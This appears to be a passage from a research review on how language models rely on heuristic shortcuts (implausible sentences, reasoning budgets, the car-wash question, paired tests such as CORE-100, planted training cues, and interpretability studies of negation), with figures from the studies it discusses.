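| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 25.5 | 20.7 | −0.4 | 8.6 |

The shortcut gave way on the easy questions. Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9%, which nearly closed the gap. The change was much smaller for DeepSeek, and that comparison is also between two different models.

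Reasoning widened Claude's gap on medium questions while improving its accuracy on both kinds of sentence, from 55.7% to 84.1% on plausible ones and from 57.4% to 71.0% on implausible ones. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whether reasoning made a model better or worse. A model that could only count the entities would score 50%, so Claude without reasoning may have understood too little of the structure for plausibility to make a difference.

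A model can also take the shortcut within its written reasoning. In a long sentence where a bicycle orbited an ambulance, Gemini reasoned that the bicycle's action was "cycled around" because that made sense. In another case, Gemini did not answer who read a mailman his rights, after reasoning that no one in the sentence did so directly. Claude found the right answer, the teacher, in 601 tokens, and DeepSeek found it in 3,498.

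The effect of extra reasoning on garden-path sentences depends heavily on the model. When Amouyal and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points on the four garden-path types. It fell by one point on sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", where it was already right 83% of the time. For small models, reasoning often lowered accuracy. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters lost 27 points on sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the 0.6-billion version lost 26 points on average across all seven structures. A small model that can't benefit from extra reasoning may therefore do better to answer quickly, even when token use doesn't matter.

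Each of these experiments compares two settings. No 2026 experiment appears to have raised the reasoning budget step by step on implausible sentences. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it uses ordinary sentences. Someone who says "Some boys play" usually means that not all of them do, although the sentence is literally true if they all do. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed, varied how long it reasoned, and asked it what the speaker believed.

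More reasoning usually made the models more literal. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, while four became less literal. GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more or less literal depending on the answer format. The same models often got better at inferences that depend on context, such as working out what an indirect reply means.

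Qwen3-8B chose "not all" more often and then less often as its reasoning budget grew. With a budget of 128 tokens, it chose "not all" 37.2 points more often than without reasoning. The difference shrank to 5.1 points at 512 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the model chose "not all" 21.8 points less often than without reasoning. Whether reasoning appears to favour what the speaker meant therefore depends on the budget tested.

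Kou and colleagues also show why reading a sentence more literally isn't always an improvement. A user who writes that some of the tests failed probably means that others passed. If a model reasons for longer and then allows that all of them may have failed, it has understood the user less well. On implausible sentences, the same shift towards the literal reading would look like more careful parsing, so evaluators should also include sentences where the speaker clearly did not mean the literal reading.

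Some shortcuts may not respond to effort. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) under increasing reasoning budgets. Susceptibility did not reliably fall in any model, even though DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ranged from about 700 to 2,800 tokens and Qwen3's from about 500 to 3,400. If a bias persists when a model reasons four times as long, too little reasoning is probably not the cause.

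### Telling the model what is at stake

A resource-rational reader also takes more care when a mistake would matter more. The evidence that models do this is weak, and none of it seems to come from tests with implausible sentences. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues offered models tips or threatened them, and found no meaningful effect on overall performance on difficult academic benchmarks. Performance on individual questions sometimes changed a great deal, but not predictably. A model may have no reason to believe such offers or threats, so we can't infer much from this result about how it would treat a real medical record.

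*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) comes closer by giving models a single token budget for questions with different scores. A good strategy is to abandon a question once further work on it is worth less than spending the same tokens elsewhere. The study tested five open-weight models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and concluded that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

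A direct test would present the same implausible sentence once as small talk and once as an instruction about a patient's medicine, with the same limit on reasoning length. If the model's errors come from a sensible trade-off between effort and accuracy, it should reason for longer and misread the sentence less often in the medical case. If it does neither, its use of the shortcut doesn't depend on how serious an error would be, though the shortcut might still save enough computation to suit low-stakes uses.

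### Changing methods as problems grow

Outside sentence comprehension, there is some evidence that models adapt their methods to the work involved. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle like finding which two of several switches control a lamp, along with the logical rule connecting the switches to the lamp and a record of trials. A model could check one pair of switches at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross out pairs that did not fit. Checking pairs requires little memory, while crossing them out requires keeping track of every pair still possible.

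Three switches form three pairs, and 16 form 120. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models mostly checked pairs in the smallest puzzles and turned to elimination as the number of switches grew. They used elimination less under the XOR rule, where the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on, and the Qwen models hardly used it there at all.

The exception makes sense because elimination achieves less per trial under XOR, which makes the simpler method more attractive. Suppose that eight of the 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit. If the lamp needs both of its switches on, only the 28 pairs among those eight remain, so one trial removes 92 of the 120 possible pairs. Under XOR, the lamp lights when exactly one of its switches is on, so 64 pairs remain.

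Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. The pattern supports the weaker claim that the choice of method depends on the structure of the problem. They report reasoning length for each size and type of puzzle, but not which method took fewer tokens on the same puzzle. The models could also have learned from human-written solutions which method is usually used for each kind of problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect a limited ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate use of resources. Both methods also give the right answer when carried out properly, so choosing between them does not mean accepting errors to save effort.

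Shortcuts did lead to errors in an older study, *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024), which tested PaLM2, Llama2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on puzzles about how many apples each person had, with irrelevant facts mixed in. Asked about Judy's apples, a model might pick a fact about Judy's mother because the name matched. Models made this kind of mistake more often when many steps remained, a trend that was clearest in PaLM2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and used heuristics beyond that point. The heuristics would then reflect limited depth and capacity rather than a saving of effort. All four models are now several generations old.

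### Good shortcuts left unused

A model can also fail by doing too much work. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on arithmetic problems that have a quick solution. For example, 98 × 14 is easier to compute as 100 × 14 minus 2 × 14. That method is exact and uses all the information in the problem, so it isn't a heuristic in the usual sense. Other problems can be solved with a heuristic. If only one of the four options for 70 × 16 ends in zero, the last digit is enough to identify the answer.

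On four-digit problems, the models took a valid shortcut in 20% to 39% of answers when asked to reason step by step, and in 68% to 86% when asked to use number sense and easy calculations. Asking for step-by-step work encourages full calculation, so the lower figures don't quite measure spontaneous behaviour. Even so, under that same request, the rate rose to between 37% and 59% on 16-digit problems, where full calculation takes much more work. Resource rationality predicts a change in this direction.

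Whether a model should have used the shortcut depends on how well it could carry it out. The number-sense prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 15 points on eight-digit problems, so its usual method was both more laborious and less accurate. The same prompt made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate, so the long method was better for that model. On a separate set of 171 problems that suited shortcuts, Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate with the prompt (65.0%) and without it (64.5%), but the prompt reduced its token use slightly, from 376 to 340.

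The models were much worse at recognising when a shortcut would help. Zhuang and colleagues paired each problem that suited a shortcut with a similar one where the numbers made the shortcut unusable. They then asked the models whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make each problem significantly faster to solve. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" for every problem of both kinds.

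## Does the answer change when the facts change?

GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to both problems in every pair. Anyone who had seen only the problems that suited a shortcut would have taken this for good judgement. Brittle failures can go unnoticed in the same way, because a model that follows a cue answers correctly whenever the cue points to the right answer. An evaluator can find out what the model is following by changing the fact that should decide the answer, leaving the cue in place, and seeing whether the answer changes.

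### Overlapping words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an early test on this principle, called HANS. It uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, so that the second must be true if the first is. They suspected that models trained on this task relied on three heuristics, and wrote sentences for which each one fails:

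| Heuristic | What it accepts | Where it fails | BERT's accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any statement made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause from the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 16% |

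Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies are averages over five sentence types for each heuristic, from a version of BERT that scored 84% on the usual test for the task. On HANS it accepted almost everything. After a passive premise, it accepted the statement practically every time, and equally often whether the roles were correct or reversed. Plausibility can't explain this, because the researchers chose people and actions that made sense either way round.

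The training data explain much of BERT's reliance on the overlap heuristic. In MNLI, the collection of 392,702 sentence pairs that BERT learned from, the heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. Those 261 errors lower accuracy over the whole collection by less than 0.1 percentage points. In about half of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle those pairs with another shortcut.

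Mechanical Turk workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate when the correct answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%), so they don't seem to have relied on overlap. People who answered GELP's questions, however, tended to say "yes" to familiar words, perhaps because they had to answer from memory.

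When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on the test. When they withheld some types of sentence from the extra training, the improvement carried over to only some of those types. In one experiment, BERT correctly rejected every inference like the one from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" to "The senators ran". But it also rejected 97% of valid inferences like the one from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran". The model would have scored perfectly on a test with only the "unless" sentences, although it had just switched from accepting nearly all such inferences to rejecting nearly all of them.

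### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media from someone who wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post for the AI company Opper, Wunderlich reports that 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" when asked once. Only five answered "drive" in all ten further runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said "drive".

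Some models gave the right answer for reasons that had little to do with the car. When Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving, its explanation was that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. A model could also answer "drive" because driving is its safe default for any question of this kind.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with a second question, in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Now walking makes sense. A model that took account of the car should switch to "walk", while one that always recommends driving will not. This is a paired test, in which two nearly identical prompts differ in one fact that should reverse the answer. In other pairs, the difference might be the object someone has to carry or a single "not".

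### A constraint that shifts the decision

Li and colleagues first looked at how models combine the distance with the reason for the trip. They asked seven open-weight models the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. They scored each prompt by subtracting the log-probability of "drive" from that of "walk", so a positive score means the model was more likely to answer "walk".

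The car-wash score fell smoothly as the distance grew, as the coffee-shop score did. If the need to bring the car had determined the answer, the car-wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance. In all seven models, the two curves had much the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount.

Six of the seven models preferred walking at the 100 metres used in the main version of the question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving because its preference for short walks was weak, not because it gave the car more weight. At 10 metres, its score fell by 3.0, from +0.9 for coffee to −2.1 for the car wash (positive scores favour walking). Qwen3-32B's score fell slightly more, by 3.5, from +8.4 to +4.9. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to the car wash by more than 100 to 1, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving by about 8 to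 1.

Adding considerations together like this is a sensible way to weigh uncertain evidence, but someone who leaves their car at home can't wash it at a car wash, however short the distance. The method can still give the right answer if the constraint has enough weight. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again had similar shapes, but four of the six models tested chose correctly at every distance.

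These scores measure a model's immediate answers, because the researchers added the word "Final:" after the prompt and read off the probabilities without letting the model write anything. A model that reasons first might do better.

### Selectivity

To test models that don't reveal their probabilities, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. Each has one version where an unstated constraint applies and another where a small edit removes it. In one scenario, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and the researchers included a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version. They finalized the scenarios before testing any model on them.

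In July 2026, ten models answered each prompt seven times by choosing between two options. Selectivity, S, measures how far the choice moves between the two versions:

S = P(constraint-respecting answer when the constraint applies) − P(the same answer when the constraint is removed)

The constraint-respecting answer is the one that the constraint requires, such as "drive" for the car wash. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions, which works out as:

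balanced accuracy = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A model that always says "drive" gets every question right when the constraint applies, but its S is 1 − 1 = 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-respecting answer every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is 1.82 ÷ 2 = 0.91. The table gives six of the ten models and the human raters, with the last two columns calculated before rounding:

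| | Constraint-respecting answer when the constraint applies | Same answer when it is removed | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
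| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, the score a model would get on a test without pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on this measure but fourth on balanced accuracy, behind DeepSeek R1, which ranks fifth on ordinary accuracy. The order of the top four is uncertain, though. The 95% confidence intervals for selectivity overlap, running from 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so testing another hundred scenarios could change their order.

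It is much clearer that ordinary accuracy, which leaves out the pairs, overstates how well all ten models perform. Every model applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than it missed one that was. Ordinary accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between these two error rates, which for Claude Opus 4.6 is (0.18 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.09.

The two errors call for different remedies. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly chose the constraint-respecting answer to both versions in 19 scenarios and mostly missed the constraint in none. GPT-OSS-120B also mostly chose the constraint-respecting answer to both versions in 19 scenarios, but it mostly missed the constraint in 14. Models missed constraints mainly in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They averaged 73% correct in these scenarios and at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 was correct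 47% of the time in these scenarios and every time in the rest.

An unnecessary drive to buy a gift card does little harm, and a cautious default might be worth having if the opposite mistake is serious. But a model with that default isn't responding to the facts of the case.

### How selective people are

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose S was 0.867. The human score is optimistic because the same ratings were also used to select the scenarios. At least four of the five raters had to agree on each version, so no scenario could have a human selectivity below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

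Keeping only the scenarios on which people agree also inflates measured selectivity, because some of that agreement is luck. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of giving the intended answer to any version, so true selectivity is 0.6. At least four people in a group of five will then give that answer about 74% of the time, and average agreement in those groups will be 89%. Keeping only the scenarios that meet this threshold would raise measured selectivity to about 0.78, even if people read no more carefully.

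A new group of people would therefore probably score below 0.867 on the same scenarios. Llama 4 Scout, at 0.41, would very likely still score lower than the new group, but DeepSeek R1, at 0.84, might not.

### Fixes that mostly disappear

A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will raise its accuracy when a constraint applies and lower it when none does. Li and colleagues checked for this by adding one of three instructions to the CORE-100 questions: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They tested each instruction on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably raised selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its score slightly, by 0.04.

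Instructing GPT-5.4 to list the conditions had seemed to help much more on the researchers' earlier benchmark, HOB, where it raised the share of prompts answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. However, HOB's versions with and without the constraint were not closely matched. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, but made it choose the constraint-respecting answer 5 points more often when there was no constraint.

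With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from questions without a constraint. On questions where a constraint applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

The two benchmarks also differ in format and scoring, so the pairing may not explain all the disagreement. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction. They also did not vary how long the models could reason, so the effect of extra reasoning on selectivity is still unknown.

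An automatic grader can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers, first with a note describing the scenario's constraint. With the note, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions without the constraint. When given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 correctly. A model used as a grader should therefore get separate instructions for the versions with and without the constraint.

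Another approach changes the cue instead of the instructions. The method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the cue in several ways and combines the model's predictions for all the versions. This substantially reduces reliance on the shortcut, but the user has to know in advance what the shortcut is and what values it can take. The method also suits only cues that should never affect the answer. Combining predictions over many distances might help when someone asks whether to walk or drive to get a car washed, but distance should decide the answer when they are going to buy a gift card.

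### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A model that follows the facts should also keep its answer when only the wording changes. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether models instead connect a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. A pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with that pattern were about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer whenever the pattern appeared.

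They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, always came in its own sentence pattern. They then tested the model with five versions of each sentence, using either the usual pattern or one that belonged to another subject. The results below are for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters. The examples come from the researchers' own illustration, not from the training sentences:

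| Version | Example | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

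The first four versions keep the pattern, while the paraphrase changes it. Accuracy means how often the model gave the answer it had learned, such as "France". Replacing words with their opposites should have lowered accuracy but barely did. Putting the same fact into another subject's pattern cut accuracy by more than half. The smaller models gave broadly similar results, so greater size didn't prevent the problem. But the pattern alone wasn't enough, since accuracy was low when the words were random.

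The result is less damning than it looks, because the researchers deliberately made the training sentences vague. In one, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something that could be a country or a continent. The sentence pattern was the best clue to which one the model should name, so it was reasonable for the model to learn to rely on it. In the second half of the test, the pattern pointed towards the wrong kind of answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to link a sentence pattern to a kind of answer, but not how often ordinary training produces such a link.

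For that, Shaib and colleagues tested models that they had not trained themselves. On one task, judging whether a post was positive or negative, the version with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy with patterns counted as usual | Accuracy with other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

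Three of the four models did much worse with the other patterns, but part of this difference comes from the method. The researchers couldn't see which patterns each model had learned, so they classed a pattern as usual for a model if the model had answered correctly with that exact wording. A model that succeeds with one wording will tend to succeed when synonyms replace a few of the words, whatever it learned in training.

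OLMo-2-7B also scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, even in the patterns counted as usual. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relied on the pattern should do well on both, so OLMo's scores suggest it relied more on particular words than on the pattern. It is the only one of the four models known to have trained on this dataset, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

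### Planted shortcuts

When researchers put a misleading cue into the training data, they know exactly what to change in the test. Researchers did this in two 2026 experiments with models that use tools or write out their reasoning.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent to answer factual questions, for which it could search the web, and to solve mathematics problems, for which it could run code. In one version, every factual question in training began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then gave the agent school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without. For an agent trained without the tag, the two rates differed by less than 2 points.

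Its accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test that looked only at final answers would have missed nearly all of this. The agent could make a pointless search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The training rewarded correct answers without regard to the searches, so it didn't discourage pointless ones either. When the researchers added a penalty for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary, the effect of the tag disappeared.

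The reverse arrangement, which put tags suggesting code on the mathematics problems, produced hardly any unnecessary code on factual questions. The meaning of the tag mattered, since tags suggesting code raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points when they accompanied the factual questions. Skill mattered too. During training the agent had become good at searching but had made little progress in mathematics, and it learned the shortcut only for search. If this holds more widely, a model that improves at a task may also become more likely to pick up a shortcut for it, but the experiment used only 1,000 training questions and a handful of tags.

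Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models to work out nested arithmetic expressions step by step. In each of six experiments, they arranged the training problems so that another feature of the written steps always agreed with the answer. In one, the final answer had already appeared as the result of an earlier step, so the model could copy it. The models solved at least 99.7% of new problems correctly when the feature still agreed with the answer. When it no longer did, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of the answers followed the feature.

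The paper explains this by the simplicity of the rules a model can learn. Suppose a model has to recognise strings with some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on every string of up to four characters. Only "01" and "0011" qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits the training data perfectly but fails on "000111". The list may be simpler than a rule that counts, and if it is, a learner that selects the simplest rule consistent with its data will choose the list.

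Writing out their working didn't protect the models here, because they found the shortcut in the working itself. A second set of models saw only the part of the problem they were solving, and their accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 99.7% after the connection broke. Limiting what a model sees is a good defence when each step needs only local information, though the researchers had planted the cue where these models couldn't see it.

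Outside such experiments, the evaluator has to find the cue first. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen suspected cues in text classifiers before building any pairs. It uses training examples that contain the cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the model predicts that label more often for these examples than for examples without the cue, the cue is worth testing with edited versions of the same text.

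### What a pair leaves open

A model can pass a paired test and still ignore the same kind of fact elsewhere. GPT-5.4 responded well to constraints about opening hours or what a shop offers but poorly to those about where an object had to be, so success with one kind would have poorly predicted success with the other. The car-wash question has also become famous, so a model may have learned the answer from online discussion. The gift-card version partly guards against this, as long as it doesn't become famous too.

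Another difficulty is that the versions without the constraint sound less natural. People rated the naturalness of every CORE-100 version from 1 to 5. In three rounds, versions with the constraint averaged 3.96, 3.99 and 4.18, while versions without it averaged 3.56, 3.40 and 3.29. Going to a car wash only to buy a gift card is unusual, and a reader might reasonably suppose that the person wants the car washed as well. A "drive" answer given for that reason is a charitable guess about what the writer meant, like a listener's assumption that "the mother gave the candle her daughter" means the daughter received the candle.

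The original question has the same weakness. Someone whose car is at home would hardly need to ask whether to walk, so a reader might conclude that the car is already at the car wash. Some of the 28.5% of people who said "walk" may have assumed this, though others probably considered only the distance.

Charitable guesses can't explain all the errors, since the CORE-100 raters read the same odd sentences and gave the intended answer about 90% of the time when the constraint was removed. An evaluator can test for charitable guessing by adding a clause that rules it out, such as a statement that the car is parked at home. If the errors continue, charitable guessing didn't cause them. If they stop, the model may have been guessing charitably or may have failed to think of the constraint.

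Li and colleagues ran a similar check on the versions where the constraint applied. Stating the constraint outright raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%, while an irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. This suggests that these models could use the constraint when it was stated. The researchers did not add such a clause to the versions without the constraint, where all ten models made most of their errors.

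## What the model computes when it takes a shortcut

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may have failed to retrieve the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have retrieved that fact but given more weight to the short distance. Both faults produce the answer "walk", so a paired test can't distinguish them. Stating that the car has to be there should fix the first fault but may do little for the second. Researchers can separate the two by changing the model's internal calculations and checking whether the answer changes.

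### Finding the parts that matter

A model keeps an internal state for each token in the text, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and units called neurons add associations learned in training. The model predicts the next word from the final token's state.

A small classifier called a probe can often detect from these states whether a sentence contained "not". But as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

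Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as three runs of the same model. For the question "What is not the capital of Spain?", they could go as follows:

1. Run the plain question, "What is the capital of Spain?", and save the internal calculations.
2. Run the negated question.
3. Run the negated question again, but replace one part of the calculation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved value from the plain question.

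If the third run moves the model back towards "Madrid", the replaced part was carrying some of the effect of "not". The size of the move is:

recovery = (patched − negated) ÷ (plain − negated)

Each term is the log-probability of "Madrid" minus that of another answer, such as "Paris". If this difference is 6 for the plain question, −2 for the negated one and 0 after patching, the recovery is (0 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2), or 25%.

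A related method removes a direction from the model's internal state. To find the direction, researchers subtract the state for each plain question from the state for its negated version, then average the differences over many pairs. This average is the change that "not" typically makes. They then subtract it from the state for a negated question. If the model goes back to the answer it gave to the plain question, it was relying on that change.

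In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used patching to study a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and in about 0.3% of the training reviews they inserted an actor's name that always went with the same verdict. Adding a name paired with negative verdicts to positive reviews then cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. Using patching, they traced the effect mainly to a few heads in the last two layers, which attended to the name and pushed the model towards a label.

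The researchers then copied only this part of the calculation into runs with an unrelated name. That reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They had found the shortcut by patching, but a good deal of the effect came through other parts of the calculation.

### Repeating the answer to a negated question

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, applied these methods to an error that current models still make. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions about general knowledge, invented worlds and pictures. They then counted how often a model gave the same answer to the negated question as to the original, using only questions it had originally answered correctly.

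All eight models did so, at rates from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. When the models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. They also repeated it more often when it was their most common answer to negated questions of that type. For example, a model that usually says "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France.

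Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" in four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. In that model, the effect passed first to words such as "the capital of" in the early layers, and from them to the final token in the middle layers. At the final token, "not" moved the internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Removing this direction raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42%. The share rose from 14% to 40% in a smaller Gemma model but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B, and it did not change in Llama at the layer tested. There is therefore good evidence for a single negation direction in Gemma, but little in Qwen or Llama.

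After this point, three things change in Gemma 3-12B:

- Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some neurons favour particular cities, such as Paris.

The neurons favoured similar candidates even when the original answer was different. The model lowers the score of its original answer, raises the score of a favoured candidate, and gets the question right if that candidate ends up ahead. It therefore doesn't seem to identify which city to exclude and then choose among the rest.

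The neurons' roles are less clear-cut than this list suggests. Those selected for favouring the alternative answer worked mostly by suppressing the original. When the researchers doubled the change in these neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1.

### When suppression is too weak

The "not" affected Gemma 3-12B's computation even when the model failed. One attention head normally attends to words like "Spain". Its attention to them fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when the model wrongly repeated itself. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the suppression was active in the failures but too weak.

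They tested this on 606 failures by strengthening the changes that "not" had made. The model still repeated its original answer in 58% of cases, compared with about 98% when they altered randomly chosen parts instead. Weak suppression is therefore a cause of the error, but strengthening it this much was often not enough to change the answer.

The link with confidence is harder to explain. If confident answers survive because the model retrieves them more strongly, the attention heads that retrieve the answer should contribute more in the failures. They did not reliably contribute more in any of the four models, and in the smaller Gemma model they contributed less.

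The researchers also trained Gemma 3-12B to shift further from answers it was confident about. On datasets not used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%. Ordinary fine-tuning on substitute answers reached 87%, but it made the model more dependent on a shortcut by teaching it a few stock replies. When the original answer was itself the stock reply, the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 19%.

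### Competition from later layers

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the failures with a different method in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six open base models (models not trained to follow instructions) of about 7 billion parameters on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores for a suitable answer ("dog") and an unsuitable one ("frog"). The suitable answer scored higher for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

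Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, negating the sentence moved the model's preference towards the right answer. For example, a model might prefer "frog" to "dog" by 150 to 1 in the positive sentence and by 3 to 1 in the negated one. It would still get the negated sentence wrong, but it would have responded strongly to the change. Some of the shift in the results may have come from the comparison sentences, which had "indeed" in place of "not". "An animal that is indeed an amphibian" could make "frog" more likely than the same phrase without "indeed".

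Zhou and colleagues got better evidence by switching off parts of the model. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the final token attend only to itself and the first token, so later heads could not bring in anything more from the sentence. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. In Llama 3.1-8B, switching off heads in the middle layers lowered accuracy. The middle layers were supplying the effect of "not", and later heads were pulling the answer back towards words that go with "amphibian". The reported accuracies slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same sentences.

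The bias towards the wrong answer seems to develop early. In saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated sentences at first dropped sharply, to below the 50% expected from guessing, and then recovered to about 50%.

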